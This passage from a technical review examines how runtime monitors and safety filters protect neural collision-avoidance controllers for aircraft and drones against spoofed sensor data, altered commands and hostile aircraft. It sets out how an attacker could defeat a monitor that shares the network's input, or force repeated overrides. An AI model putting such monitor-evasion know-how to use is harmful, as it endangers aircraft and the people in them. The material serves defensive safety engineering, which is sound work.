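The F-16 result has another limit. The perturbations in this study move the system to a different real state, as turbulence might move a jet, and the controller and shield both receive the new state correctly. The attack that Wang and colleagues studied leaves the aircraft where it is and changes only the numbers that report its state.

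Suppose an intruder is 6,000 feet away. If a gust pushes the ownship 300 feet closer, the detector receives the true range of 5,700 feet and can respond. If the true range is 5,700 feet but an attacker makes the detector receive 6,000, the detector may classify an unsafe state as safe.

The figure of 96.4% therefore measures how often the shield recovers from real disturbances, not how often it would cope with false data. Xiong and colleagues call the disturbances adversarial attacks and discuss them alongside studies that alter a network's input, so readers could easily confuse the two. A detector with its own correct data might also protect a network that receives false data, but they did not test that case.

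### Changing the command after the network

An attacker can also overwrite the network's command before it reaches the motors, without changing the input. A monitor that checks the command before it is overwritten will approve the original, but the aircraft will carry out the altered one.

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) places a small neural network between a drone's neural controller and its motors to correct altered commands. In training, a "teacher" version of this monitor receives full information about each simulated attack, including its size and duration. A "student" version then learns to make the same corrections from the drone's recent movements and commands. Only the student runs in flight, where it passes each command through or repairs it, so the drone can continue its mission instead of landing.

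The controller produces four values: pitch, roll, thrust and an overall speed setting. In the tests, the drone had to follow a series of waypoints while an attacker altered one or all of these values.

| | No guard | Robustly trained controller | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed, one value altered | 40% | 50% | 95% |
| Missions that crashed, one value altered | 47% | 36% | 0% |
| Missions completed, all four altered | 0% | 0% | 67% |

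The robustly trained controller, ARMOR, helps so little here because it was designed to withstand false sensor data, whereas this attack leaves the controller's input normal and makes its change later. ASGARD has the opposite limitation, because Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude attacks on sensors, so the student always receives accurate data on the drone's movements.

Salehi and Pattabiraman's tests include small changes that build up gradually and attacks on values that were not attacked in training. The monitor is learned and has not been proved correct, and the drone was following a route, not avoiding traffic. The researchers assume that the attacker cannot modify the monitor itself, and they argue that placing it just before the motors leaves less time for tampering. The monitor cannot correct a command that is altered after the check. A collision avoidance monitor has the same limit,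 so it needs to check the advisory that the pilot or autopilot will actually receive.

### Voting over noisy copies of the input

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, tried a guard with no separate fallback. Their network keeps airliners apart on fixed routes by telling each one every 12 seconds to slow down, speed up or hold its speed. The safety module runs the same network many times:

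1. It makes five copies of the input and adds random noise to each, changing every value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It runs the network five times on each copy, each time switching off about a fifth of the units in two of its layers at random.
3. For each copy, it draws one action at random, with the actions that came up more often having a better chance.
4. The five copies vote, and the most common action goes to the aircraft.

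Guo and colleagues trained the network on a simple sector of airspace and tested it on three more complex ones. They counted the aircraft that crossed each sector without a conflict, defined as coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. The maximum count appears to be 30.

| Test sector | Network alone | Noise only | Switched-off units only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
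| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

The module helped in every sector, most of all in heavy traffic. When aircraft entered sector C at shorter intervals, the number that had no conflict rose from 18.80 to 29.20. But combining the two methods was never the best choice, and in sectors C and D each method did better alone.

These tests had no attacker, and voting may not stop one. Voting works when the copies fail independently. If each copy had an 80% chance of giving the right action, at least three of the five would be right 94% of the time. But an attacker alters the input before the module copies it, so all five copies contain the same false value. The added noise may hide a very small change, but it will not correct a range or position that is wrong by much more than the noise.

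### Searching for failures with hostile aircraft

An attacker could also fly an aircraft dangerously without falsifying any data. A later study by Guo, Brittain and Wei, *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, used adaptive stress testing to look for such cases. This method uses each failure to guide the search for more, instead of sampling situations at random.

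Each simulation sent 30 airliners through a sector with two crossing routes. A separation network controlled most of them. A second neural network controlled one, two or five hostile aircraft and was rewarded for bringing them close to others. The hostile aircraft could change speed but not leave their routes. For comparison, Guo and colleagues ran simulations in which these aircraft changed speed at random. In some tests, a further ten aircraft received no traffic data and held their speed.

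The table gives the average number of aircraft in conflict per simulation, over 200 simulations. A conflict again means that aircraft are less than 3 nautical miles apart, a limit about 36 times the 500-foot horizontal threshold for an NMAC.

| Hostile aircraft | Trained to cause conflicts | Random speed changes | Trained, with ten aircraft cut off | Random, with ten aircraft cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
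| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 8.09 | 7.28 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 9.58 | 7.60 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 13.12 | 9.27 |

A single trained hostile aircraft was very effective at causing conflicts. Conflicts between it and the aircraft controlled by the separation network accounted for 1.84 of the 2.02. If each conflict involved two aircraft, the hostile aircraft caused a conflict in about nine out of ten simulations. With five hostile aircraft and full communication, training made almost no difference, perhaps because five erratic aircraft cause many conflicts even without training. Losing traffic data did more harm than adding hostile aircraft, although the aircraft without data had also stopped trying to avoid others.

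The search also found failures without an attacker, in a separate set of tests where the separation network controlled every aircraft and the program varied only their minimum and maximum speeds. The worst combination the program found put an average of 5.40 aircraft in conflict, about as many as five hostile aircraft did. One likely reason is that a higher minimum speed leaves less room to slow down. An engineer could use this result to decide which speed ranges to add to the training data.

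Stress testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. Guo and colleagues report no tests with their 2021 safety module attached, so we do not know how many of these conflicts it would have prevented. In all these tests, the separation network received accurate data about the aircraft it could observe, including the hostile ones.

### A proved monitor beside an attacked network

A non-exhaustive literature search found no published test in which an attacker tried to defeat a proved shield on an aircraft collision avoidance network. The closest is the study by Wang and colleagues, but its safety check is learned and takes the same input as the resolver.

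Existing proofs cover much of the case in which an attacker can alter only the network's input. The Simplex proof by Phan and colleagues holds for any command the network gives, including those an attacker provokes. It applies only if the monitor has its own correct data, the attacker cannot change the advisory after the check, and the intruder stays within the motion limits the proof assumes. The X-62 VISTA flights lend the argument some practical support.

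An attack can still reduce the safety margin when the shield prevents an NMAC. Suppose the attacker keeps the network's advisory at "clear of conflict" throughout the head-on encounter described earlier. The monitor accepts this advisory until the ownship is about 8,100 feet from the intruder, the last point at which the fallback could still work. The ownship then makes a strong turn and barely achieves the required 500 feet of separation. Without the attack, the network could have advised a turn earlier and left a larger margin.

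The attacker could also exploit the way the network regains control after an override. One version of the Neural Simplex Architecture determines whether to return control by simulating the network a few steps ahead. If the simulation uses correct data, the network will perform well in it and regain control. The attacker can then alter the network's input again and force another override. The proof still rules out an NMAC, but the ownship may keep switching between the network's advisories and the fallback's.

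## What happens when the network and the monitor read the same false data?

The proofs behind monitors and shields show that advisory a is safe if the encounter is in state x. In flight, the monitor cannot observe x directly, so it tests whether a is safe in the tracker's estimate, x̂. If the estimate is wrong, the advisory can pass the test and the aircraft can still collide, even though the proof and the software are correct.

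To put this more exactly, let S(a) be the set of states in which the proof shows that advisory a is safe. The monitor checks that x̂ is in S(a). An engineer who wants to conclude that the aircraft is safe needs a further premise:

if x̂ is in S(a), then x is in S(a)

This premise is about sensors, transponders and tracking software, so a proof about advisories and aircraft motion does not support it. When x̂ is false, a good network that also reads x̂ makes the problem worse, because it picks an advisory that suits x̂ and therefore passes the monitor's test.

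### A 6,000-foot error

In a hypothetical example, two aircraft at the same altitude fly head-on at 200 feet per second each, the speed Christensen and colleagues give for both aircraft in HCAS. The gap closes at 400 feet per second. The aircraft are 6,000 feet apart, but a fault makes the tracker report 12,000.

The monitor's designers set it to intervene when 25 seconds remain. It divides 12,000 by 400, gets 30 seconds and leaves the network in control. In fact only 15 seconds remain, so the monitor should have intervened 10 seconds ago.

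If the error stays at 6,000 feet, the monitor intervenes five seconds later, when the reported range is 10,000 feet and the true range is 4,000. Suppose the fallback is a strong turn that begins one second after the monitor intervenes, and the intruder keeps flying straight.

| Time left when the monitor intervenes | True range | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds (as designed) | 10,000 ft | about 2,800 ft |
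| 15 seconds | 6,000 ft | about 1,000 ft |
| 10 seconds (with the false range) | 4,000 ft | about 420 ft |

The last case counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC) under the 500-foot horizontal threshold. A simple plausibility check would not catch the false track, because the track moves smoothly and has the right closing speed.

A safety net does no better with this input. It rounds 12,000 feet to the nearest range on its grid and returns the table's advisory for that point, which is correct for the encounter in the false data rather than the real one. The advisory may well be "clear of conflict", which Damour and colleagues found to be by far the most common answer at long range. The safety net still agrees with the table at every grid point, as its designers promised.

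### Missed and needless overrides

The monitor in this example fails to override an advisory that is unsafe in the true state. False data can also make the monitor override a safe advisory. Suppose an intruder will pass two miles to the left, but a false bearing places it straight ahead. The monitor rejects "clear of conflict" and the fallback turns the aircraft unnecessarily, perhaps towards a third aircraft.

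Some failures fit neither description. If the danger is real but the intruder's measured bearing is wrong, the monitor may be right to intervene, but the fallback may then turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains and the loss of availability it causes. Missed overrides add to the remaining danger, and needless ones reduce availability. Moving the threshold to make one kind of error less frequent usually makes the other more frequent. In the example, a monitor that intervened at 40 seconds instead of 25 would compensate for the 6,000-foot error, because it would act at a true range of 10,000 feet. But whenever the data were accurate, it would take control 15 seconds earlier than necessary.

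*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile phone networks, proves that an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe situation and an unsafe one look identical. Any monitor that relies on those measurements, whatever its threshold, must then either interrupt the safe situation or miss the unsafe one.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) caused missed overrides on a real drone in *Secure Safety Filter*. A conventional controller flew the drone around a circuit inside a square boundary, and an ordinary barrier-function filter was supposed to keep it inside. The team falsified one of the position measurements in four ways, first in simulation and then in flight.

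With the filter running, two kinds of false data took the drone across the boundary in both simulation and flight tests. Random noise did not, because the filter had enough margin to absorb it. A small constant offset was harmless in simulation, but a larger one in the flight tests took the drone outside. Tan and colleagues also built a filter that allows for false measurements, and it kept the drone inside in all four cases. The tests involved no other aircraft, and the team injected the false data in software instead of attacking the sensors.

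### When one altimeter misled everyone

Aircraft in service have had shared-input failures without any attacker or neural network. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, describes one in *Serious incident between the Cessna Citation 525 CJ registered F-HGPG* (2023). On 12 January 2022, a business jet was climbing out of Paris when the instruments on the captain's side began showing a false speed and altitude. The transponder was broadcasting the altitude from those instruments.

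The two pilots noticed that their altimeters disagreed and asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar screen showed. The controller's figure came from the jet's own transponder, which was sending the same faulty reading that the captain's altimeter showed, so the match only seemed to confirm the captain's reading. The crew kept climbing to what they thought was 27,000 feet, while the other altimeter, which was working, showed about 28,500.

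The transponder data placed an approaching Embraer 170 airliner 1,000 feet above the jet, but the airliner was actually below it. The two passed about 665 feet apart vertically and 1.5 nautical miles apart horizontally. The air traffic control system gave no conflict alert because it calculated a steady separation of 1,000 feet. The airliner's collision avoidance system gave no warning either, and the BEA found no fault in it. A neural resolver and a monitor on the airliner would have received the same false value if both had used the broadcast altitude.

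In this case the aircraft stayed well outside the horizontal NMAC threshold. In an earlier case, in June 2010, two aircraft came much closer. A small turboprop cleared for 27,000 feet was flying at 29,000 because of a leak in the line that supplied its altimeter, and it met an Air France Airbus there. The Airbus crew made an emergency manoeuvre, and the crews estimated that the aircraft passed 15 to 30 metres apart horizontally and about 100 feet vertically. Neither the controllers nor the automatic systems had detected the conflict.

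The BEA points out that a single air data fault can take an aircraft off its assigned altitude, mislead the pilots and controllers, and disable the collision warnings, all at once. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of these protections as if they were independent would badly underestimate the risk. The fault on the business jet had also appeared in 2017, 2019 and 2021, with an altitude error of up to 4,000 feet in 2017. The BEA's *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025) describes another air data failure, in March 2025, in which the altitude deviation went undetected.

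### Drones that share one GPS picture

Small drones depend even more on shared data, because they all use GPS to get the positions they broadcast to one another. In the traffic that Zongo and colleagues simulate, one source of GPS interference can therefore corrupt every row of the network's input.

Zongo and colleagues allow errors to differ from drone to drone, which can make the distances between drones wrong. Those distances would still be right if interference shifted every position by the same amount in the same direction. In the study, each position can be wrong by up to 60 metres along each of two axes, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees. If two drones have opposite position errors, the distance between them along one axis could be wrong by 120 metres, which is more than the study's 100-metre threshold for an NMAC.

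Every second, the network receives false traffic data with probability R and true data otherwise. The false data is close to the most harmful possible within the error bounds. The simulated airspace has two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, which cross and later merge. Drones modelled on Amazon's MK30 enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, cruise at 20 metres per second and take account of up to five others within 500 metres.

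Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on accurate data. They then trained a robust network on data with varying amounts of corruption, with one penalty for acting differently on the true and corrupted data and another for departing from the ordinary network's behavior when the data were accurate. Each result is an average over 100 simulated episodes.

| Chance of a false picture each second | Ordinary network | Robust network |
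|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25% | almost no NMACs | almost no NMACs |
| About 35% | NMACs rising steeply | almost no NMACs |
| 95% | about 18 NMACs per episode | about 5 NMACs per episode |

Both penalties were necessary. Without the second, training became unstable and the network had many NMACs even with accurate data. Without the first, its performance fell sharply once R passed about 50%.

The 35% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulation applies the chance of corruption separately each second. At 35%, a run of false data lasts 1.5 seconds on average, in which a drone flies about 30 metres. True data usually returns in time to correct a bad decision. At 95%, an average run lasts 20 seconds and 400 metres, and the robust network no longer prevents every NMAC.

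Real GPS deception is usually persistent. The false position can drift slowly and smoothly from the true one, so the implied motion stays physically plausible. Zongo and colleagues state that their model does not cover an attacker who maintains one consistent deception over many steps, and they expect the robust network's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. They compared the robust network only with the ordinary one, not with other ways of training for robustness, and left out delayed and lost broadcasts.

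The study includes a mathematical guarantee, which limits how much expected reward the network can lose to false data:

expected loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

Here γ is the discount factor, Q_max is the largest absolute score of any action, and B is an upper bound on how differently the network acts on the true and false pictures. If it acts the same way on both, B can be zero and there is no loss.

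The study uses a γ of 0.99, so at R = 35% the limit is about 35 × Q_max × √(2B). Two scores can never differ by more than 2 × Q_max, so the formula is informative only if B is below roughly 0.0017. Zongo and colleagues do not report the value of B they achieved in training. The formula limits lost reward, not the number of NMACs, and it assumes that corruption occurs independently at each step.

Zongo and colleagues considered barrier functions but decided against them because these methods often need an exact model of how the aircraft move, their true state, or a central coordinator, and drones with unreliable GPS may have none of these. A barrier-function filter on each drone would have to get its distances from the same broadcasts the network uses. Training the network to tolerate false data avoids that problem, but leaves the drone with no separate check if the training falls short.

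### Why monitors end up sharing their input

Safety engineers call this problem a common cause failure, in which a single fault disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must find and remove common causes before they may treat the learned component as unrelated to safety and apply the strict requirements to the monitor alone. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a similar input data stream as an example of a common cause.

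The obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, but *Certified Control* (2021) explains why this is difficult for self-driving cars. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to notice real danger and tolerant enough not to intervene needlessly. A simple sensor system can be verified but cannot be both sensitive and tolerant. The car's full perception system can be both, but it is too complex to verify, and a monitor that uses it inherits its errors.

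The conflict may be milder in aviation, where a transponder reports an aircraft's altitude directly and no software has to recognise the aircraft in an image. But the altimeter incidents show that even a simple, precise report can be wrong.

A monitor can also compare its measurements with one another over time. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex, the method behind the monitor formula that Teuber and colleagues used, to quantities that the sensors cannot measure exactly. The monitor infers information about these quantities from how others change. Such comparisons can expose a track that jumps or moves impossibly fast, but the measurements in a smooth false track, like the one in the 6,000-foot example, would be consistent with one another.

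### Why a guard with shared input is still worth having

Many of a network's errors occur even when its data are correct. The failures found by Bak and Tran, and by Teuber and colleagues, all arose in exactly known states. A monitor that shares the network's tracker can still catch such errors.

As an invented example, suppose that in 10,000 dangerous encounters the network makes 100 unsafe errors, and that false data misleads both the network and the monitor in another 5. A monitor that catches 99 of the network's 100 errors reduces the number of encounters that go wrong from 105 to 6. Even a monitor that caught all 100 would leave the 5 caused by false data, so better sensors would then help more than a better monitor.

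A verified monitor also gives some protection against an attacker who slightly alters the shared data. Near a border between advisory regions, a small change in range can reverse the turn the network advises. The monitor reads the altered range too, but in most cases a turn towards an intruder at 5,900 feet is about as dangerous as one at 6,000, so it still rejects the turn. If the speeds and headings are correct, an error of 100 feet in the intruder's position changes the predicted closest approach for a given manoeuvre by at most 100 feet. The monitor can tolerate that error by requiring 600 feet of separation instead of 500. The attacker therefore has to falsify the encounter enough to make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

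A learned monitor may not offer this protection, because small changes can mislead it just as they mislead the network. The attacks on Wang and colleagues' built-in safety check showed this.

Larger errors can also defeat a verified monitor. The figure of 5 encounters in 10,000 applies to false data that occurs by chance. An attacker who can falsify the shared estimate at will could cause the same failure in any encounter they choose.

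## Can a safety filter allow for false sensor data?

A safety filter can allow for false data if its designers know how wrong the data might be. Instead of testing an advisory only in the state that the tracker reports, the filter tests it in every state the aircraft might really be in. Let X̄ be the set of these possible states and S(a), as before, the set of states in which advisory a is provably safe. The filter passes the advisory only if:

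X̄ ⊆ S(a)

If the true state x is in X̄, it is also in S(a), so the advisory is safe. Engineers no longer have to show that the estimate is close enough to x for each advisory, only that x is in X̄.

A larger set of possible states is more likely to contain the true one, but it leaves fewer advisories that are safe in all of them. Suppose an intruder is close and almost straight ahead, and its measured bearing could be wrong by a few degrees either way. A left turn may be safe only if the intruder is slightly to the right, and a right turn only if it is slightly to the left. In that case, no advisory is safe in every possible state.

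### How GUARDIAN works

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, describe a filter for vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their own state, for example from a camera image. An attacker who slightly alters the image can make the network report a false position. The filter uses the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, the smallest safety margin the vehicle can still guarantee from each state. In operation, GUARDIAN repeats five steps:

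1. It takes the observation it has received and assumes that the attacker changed each number in it by at most ε. The true observation must then lie in a known box around the received one.
2. A verification tool called CROWN computes upper and lower limits on what the network could report for any observation in the box. These limits may be wider than necessary, but never too narrow.
3. GUARDIAN widens the limits by the network's largest error on unaltered observations, which engineers determine after training. This gives the set X̄.
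4. For the proposed action u, it finds the worst next value, Φ(X̄, u) = min V(f(s, u, d)). The minimum is over every possible state s in X̄ and every disturbance d, such as wind, and f gives the next state.
5. If Φ is zero or more, the action passes. Otherwise, GUARDIAN substitutes the action with the highest Φ.

Even the substituted action may have a negative Φ, in which case it is not safe in every possible state. Rober and colleagues prove that the vehicle still stays safe if it starts in a state from which safety is possible and two assumptions hold:

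- **Near the edge of the safe region, one direction of control is right for every possible state.** If an aircraft is near the left edge of a runway, for instance, steering further right never makes it less safe, wherever exactly it is.
- **The attack and the network's own error are small enough.** Whenever the filter intervenes, every possible state must be either near the edge, where the same direction of control works for all of them, or so far inside the safe region that any action is safe for one step.

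The proof relies on at least one action being safe in the true state, although the filter does not know which. If steering right helps in every possible state near the edge, the hardest right turn is at least as safe as that unknown action. This argument works for a single control, such as a steering angle. Engineers can check the first assumption at design time, but the system must check the second during operation because it depends on the current observation. If that check fails, the theorem no longer applies.

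### Two tests under attack

In the first test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimated its sideways position and heading from images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Each step took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop computer, less than the 0.1 seconds the system had between actions.

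Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 trajectories with different starting states and random disturbances, and all of them stayed on the runway. For about three metres of the route, X̄ extended past the runway's edge, so no action could pass the test for every state in it. The filter commanded the hardest right turn, as the theorem requires, and this kept every sampled trajectory safe. All the trajectories follow the observations and commands from one attacked run, so the sample covers many possible true positions but not a range of attacks.

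In the second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks while following a roughly circular route inside a 10-metre square. The attacker altered the measured distances by up to 0.05 to make the vehicle seem closer to the centre than it was, so that it drifted outwards. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which assumed the estimate was correct, let the vehicle leave the square in some runs. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 20 runs for each of two landmark layouts.

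An attack that changed the measurements by the same amount caused a larger error where most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because they gave little information about position across that diagonal. In those places, GUARDIAN's set of possible states grew and the vehicle kept further from the boundary. A fixed margin large enough for the worst place on the route would restrict the vehicle everywhere else. This test ran faster than the taxiing test, at about 0.004 seconds per step, because its network was smaller.

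### Adding a margin to a barrier function

A control barrier function limits how quickly a vehicle may use up its safety margin h. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a version for vehicles with imperfect measurements and tested it on a simulated Segway. The engineer supplies a bound δ on the distance between the estimated state x̂ and the true one. The condition becomes:

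dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + δ × (c₁ + c₂‖u‖)

The filter calculates dh/dt at the estimated state. The constants c₁ and c₂ reflect how quickly the terms in the condition can change with the state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command.

In the earlier altitude example, the aircraft may descend each second by a tenth of its height above the minimum. Because c₁ is 0.1 and c₂ is zero, the filter subtracts δ from the measured height. If the measured height is 1,000 feet and could be 900 feet too high, the aircraft may descend at only 10 feet per second instead of 100. That limit is right if the error is 900 feet, but ten times too strict if the measurement is accurate.

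As long as the error stays within δ, the vehicle stays in the original safe set. But if δ is too large, there may be no command that meets the condition. A stronger command does not always help, because it also increases the c₂ term.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) shows how to build the filter without knowing δ. Its robust barrier function adds a term such as γ₁y + γ₂y² to the condition, where y measures how strongly the command affects the safety margin. The engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂, and needs an error bound only to work out what the filter guarantees. The vehicle stays in the original safe set if the errors are small, but only in an enlarged set if they are larger. For two aircraft that must stay 500 feet apart, the filter might then guarantee only 400 feet, which would allow an NMAC.

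Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot in a corridor that extended one unit to each side of its centre. With an ordinary barrier function, errors as small as 0.1 let the robot leave the corridor. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed inside, but even when the error was only 0.1, it hardly left the middle of the corridor and stopped following its route. Very high settings can reduce the error that the filter tolerates, because they make the commands change sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate.

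*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by adjusting γ₁ and γ₂ during operation. Its program samples possible errors around the current estimate and chooses the settings that keep the enlarged set as small as possible. The program needs an up-to-date error bound, which the navigation system usually provides. But the samples may miss the worst error, and with large errors the guarantee still covers only the enlarged set. The team tested the method on a tracked robot driving among obstacles.

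Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with all three kinds of barrier function in a simple simulation where a single variable had to stay between −1 and 1. The sensor was much more vulnerable near the lower limit. According to the sensor's formula, a disturbance of 0.1 in the measurement shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near −1 but by only about 0.02 near 1.

| Filter | Disturbance of 0.1 | Disturbance of 0.2 |
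|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | Could not always find a permitted command |
| Robust, fixed settings | Safe, but equally cautious at both limits | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| Robust, adjusted settings | Crossed the lower limit | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| GUARDIAN | Safe, and cautious mainly near the lower limit | Safe |

In this example, GUARDIAN's guarantee holds as long as X̄ does not extend past both limits at once. If it did, the filter could not determine which way to push. The comparison somewhat favors GUARDIAN because its designers chose the example and, as they acknowledge, the other filters were not designed to handle attacks.

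### When no action is safe in every possible state

A filter can choose a safe action at every step and still lead the vehicle to a state where no safe action exists. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated two-variable system that must stay out of a region around the origin. The estimate of each variable could be off by up to 0.5. The filter always used the smallest command that was safe in every state the system might have been in, yet from several starting points the system reached states where no such command existed.

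The problem arises near the line between states where a positive command increases the safety margin and states where a negative one does, because the filter cannot determine which side the system is on. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore add a second barrier function that keeps the system well to one side, where the correct direction of command is always the same. An aircraft could similarly commit to passing an intruder on one side while their relative position is still clear.

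This method guarantees that a safe command always exists, however large the error, provided the filter knows a set that contains the true state, but it shrinks the original safe region. The proof assumes no limit on command strength, so an aircraft that can turn at no more than 3 degrees per second may be unable to produce the command the filter needs.

### Comparing redundant sensors

A bound on the size of the error is of little use if an attacker can make a sensor report anything at all. The secure safety filter that Tan and colleagues flew on a drone instead assumes a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. If there are p sensors and the attacker controls at most s, the filter works as follows:

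1. It takes every possible group of p − s sensors.
2. For each group, it uses recent measurements and commands to work out where the vehicle would be if all the sensors in the group were intact.
3. It discards a group if its measurements contradict one another or the equations of motion by more than ordinary noise allows.
4. It chooses the command closest to the intended one that is safe in all the remaining states.

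At least one group contains only intact sensors, so the true state is always among the states the filter considers. The engineer has to know the largest possible noise in an intact sensor, but not the size of the error the attacker introduces.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how many spare sensors the aircraft has. If two altimeters disagree and one may be false, the aircraft could be at either altitude, so the filter needs a command that is safe at both. If there are three altimeters and only one is false, the false one can be identified because the other two agree. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule for a vehicle with up to s false sensors. If the vehicle's state can still be worked out after removing any s sensors, the filter is safe as long as it can always find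 a suitable command. If the state can be worked out after removing any 2s sensors, such a command always exists, provided the measurements from intact sensors and the model of the vehicle's motion are exact.

In one simulation, a vehicle had five sensors, two of which reported a smooth and physically plausible false path. The vehicle's remote controller used only those two and steered it out of its permitted band. With a filter that compared all five sensors, the vehicle stayed within the band.

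The filter still has to treat the attacker's false state as possible, so false data can restrict the vehicle even when they cannot make it unsafe. In one drone flight, a constant offset in the measured position made the drone keep further from one side of its area. The flights were also easier than real use would be, because the team copied one set of sensor data to make the second, then altered one of the two. When the filter found no safe command, it commanded the drone to stop, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight.

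For collision avoidance, the difficult part is counting the sensors that one attack could affect. Two GPS receivers on the same drone may both accept the same false signal, and would then count as two attacked sensors. An intruder's broadcast position is a single source, however many ownship components receive it. To check it, the ownship needs another way to measure the intruder's position, such as radar or a camera.

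### Predicting how the uncertainty will change

Many trackers report each estimate with a covariance, which describes how large the error is likely to be. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include both in the state for which they compute the value function. The filter can then allow for the present uncertainty and how it will grow or shrink as the vehicle moves.

The calculation assumes a worst-case opponent who controls the disturbances and decides how far each new measurement departs from the tracker's prediction, up to κ standard deviations. The unsafe region expands by κ standard deviations of the position error. With κ = 3 and two uncertain position coordinates, the filter guarantees at least a 98.9% chance that the vehicle is not in collision at any given moment. With κ = 2, the guaranteed minimum is 86.5%.

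These figures do not apply to a whole encounter. If a 1.1% risk arose independently once a second for a minute, the chance of at least one collision would be almost 50%. The actual risk should be much lower, because real errors are not independent from one second to the next and the worst-case calculation is cautious. However, Paudel and Borquez have not proved a limit for it.

One simulation resembles an aircraft encounter. A pursuer tries to hit another vehicle that flies at the same speed but can turn faster, and they collide if they come within 0.25 distance units of each other. The table shows results from 7,500 runs for each filter at each level of starting uncertainty, and its ranges cover three levels.

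| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4% | – |
| Standard Hamilton-Jacobi | 24.3–30.4% | 20–23% |
| Standard, with the largest fixed margin | 4.1–7.2% | 53–86% |
| Barrier function using the covariance | 3.8–7.7% | 51–76% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 91–100% |

The standard filter hardly helped, because it treated the estimate as correct and intervened too late. The estimation-aware filter prevented most collisions but intervened in nearly every run. Its unsafe region was on average 13.6 to 37 times as large as it would be if positions were known perfectly. This is partly because Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the sensors very noisy.

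Allowing for changes in uncertainty can also make a filter less cautious than a fixed margin. In another test, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle while its position measurements became less accurate with distance from a beacon. With the standard filter, the car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. The estimation-aware filter and the largest fixed margin prevented every collision, but the estimation-aware filter was active 29% of the time, compared with 49% for the fixed margin.

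None of these tests involved an attacker. The guarantee requires the errors to follow a normal distribution and the covariance to be correct, or at least not too small. In the trackers that Paudel and Borquez use, the covariance depends on the noise the designer expects, not on how far the measurements stray. A false track would therefore not increase the covariance, so the filter would add no extra margin.

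### From one vehicle to two aircraft

Rober and colleagues did not test GUARDIAN on encounters between aircraft, and its first assumption may fail in some of the most dangerous encounters. A taxiing aircraft near the left edge of a runway should always steer right, but when an intruder is almost straight ahead and its bearing is uncertain, there may be no turn direction that helps in every possible state. The proof also covers only one control at a time. The landmark vehicle had two controls, but its motion could be split into two separate problems. Turns and climbs in an encounter are harder to separate, because either can prevent an NMAC.

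The value function is also hard to compute, because each added variable makes the grid many times larger. An encounter at equal altitude with changing speeds already has five variables. GUARDIAN adds no variables for uncertainty, but Estimation-Aware Reachability would add 15 if all five were uncertain, for a total of 20.

Paudel and Borquez avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the value function, which has worked for up to nine variables. Where they could compare the network's results with the grid's in the pursuit problem, the network wrongly marked about 4% to 8.5% of the grid's unsafe region as safe. The proof applies to the exact value function, so a filter that uses this approximation has an unverified network inside the monitor.

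Even with unlimited computing power, the designer would have to choose an error bound. In the invented head-on encounter described earlier, the aircraft close at 400 feet per second and the reported range is 6,000 feet too long. The monitor should intervene at a true range of 10,000 feet, 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet. To allow for an error of up to B feet, it has to intervene when the reported range is 10,000 + B feet.

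| Assumed bound B | How much too early the monitor acts if the data are accurate | Closest approach with the 6,000-foot error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 0 seconds | about 420 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 2.5 seconds | about 680 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 7.5 seconds | about 1,400 ft |
| 6,000 ft | 15 seconds | about 2,800 ft |

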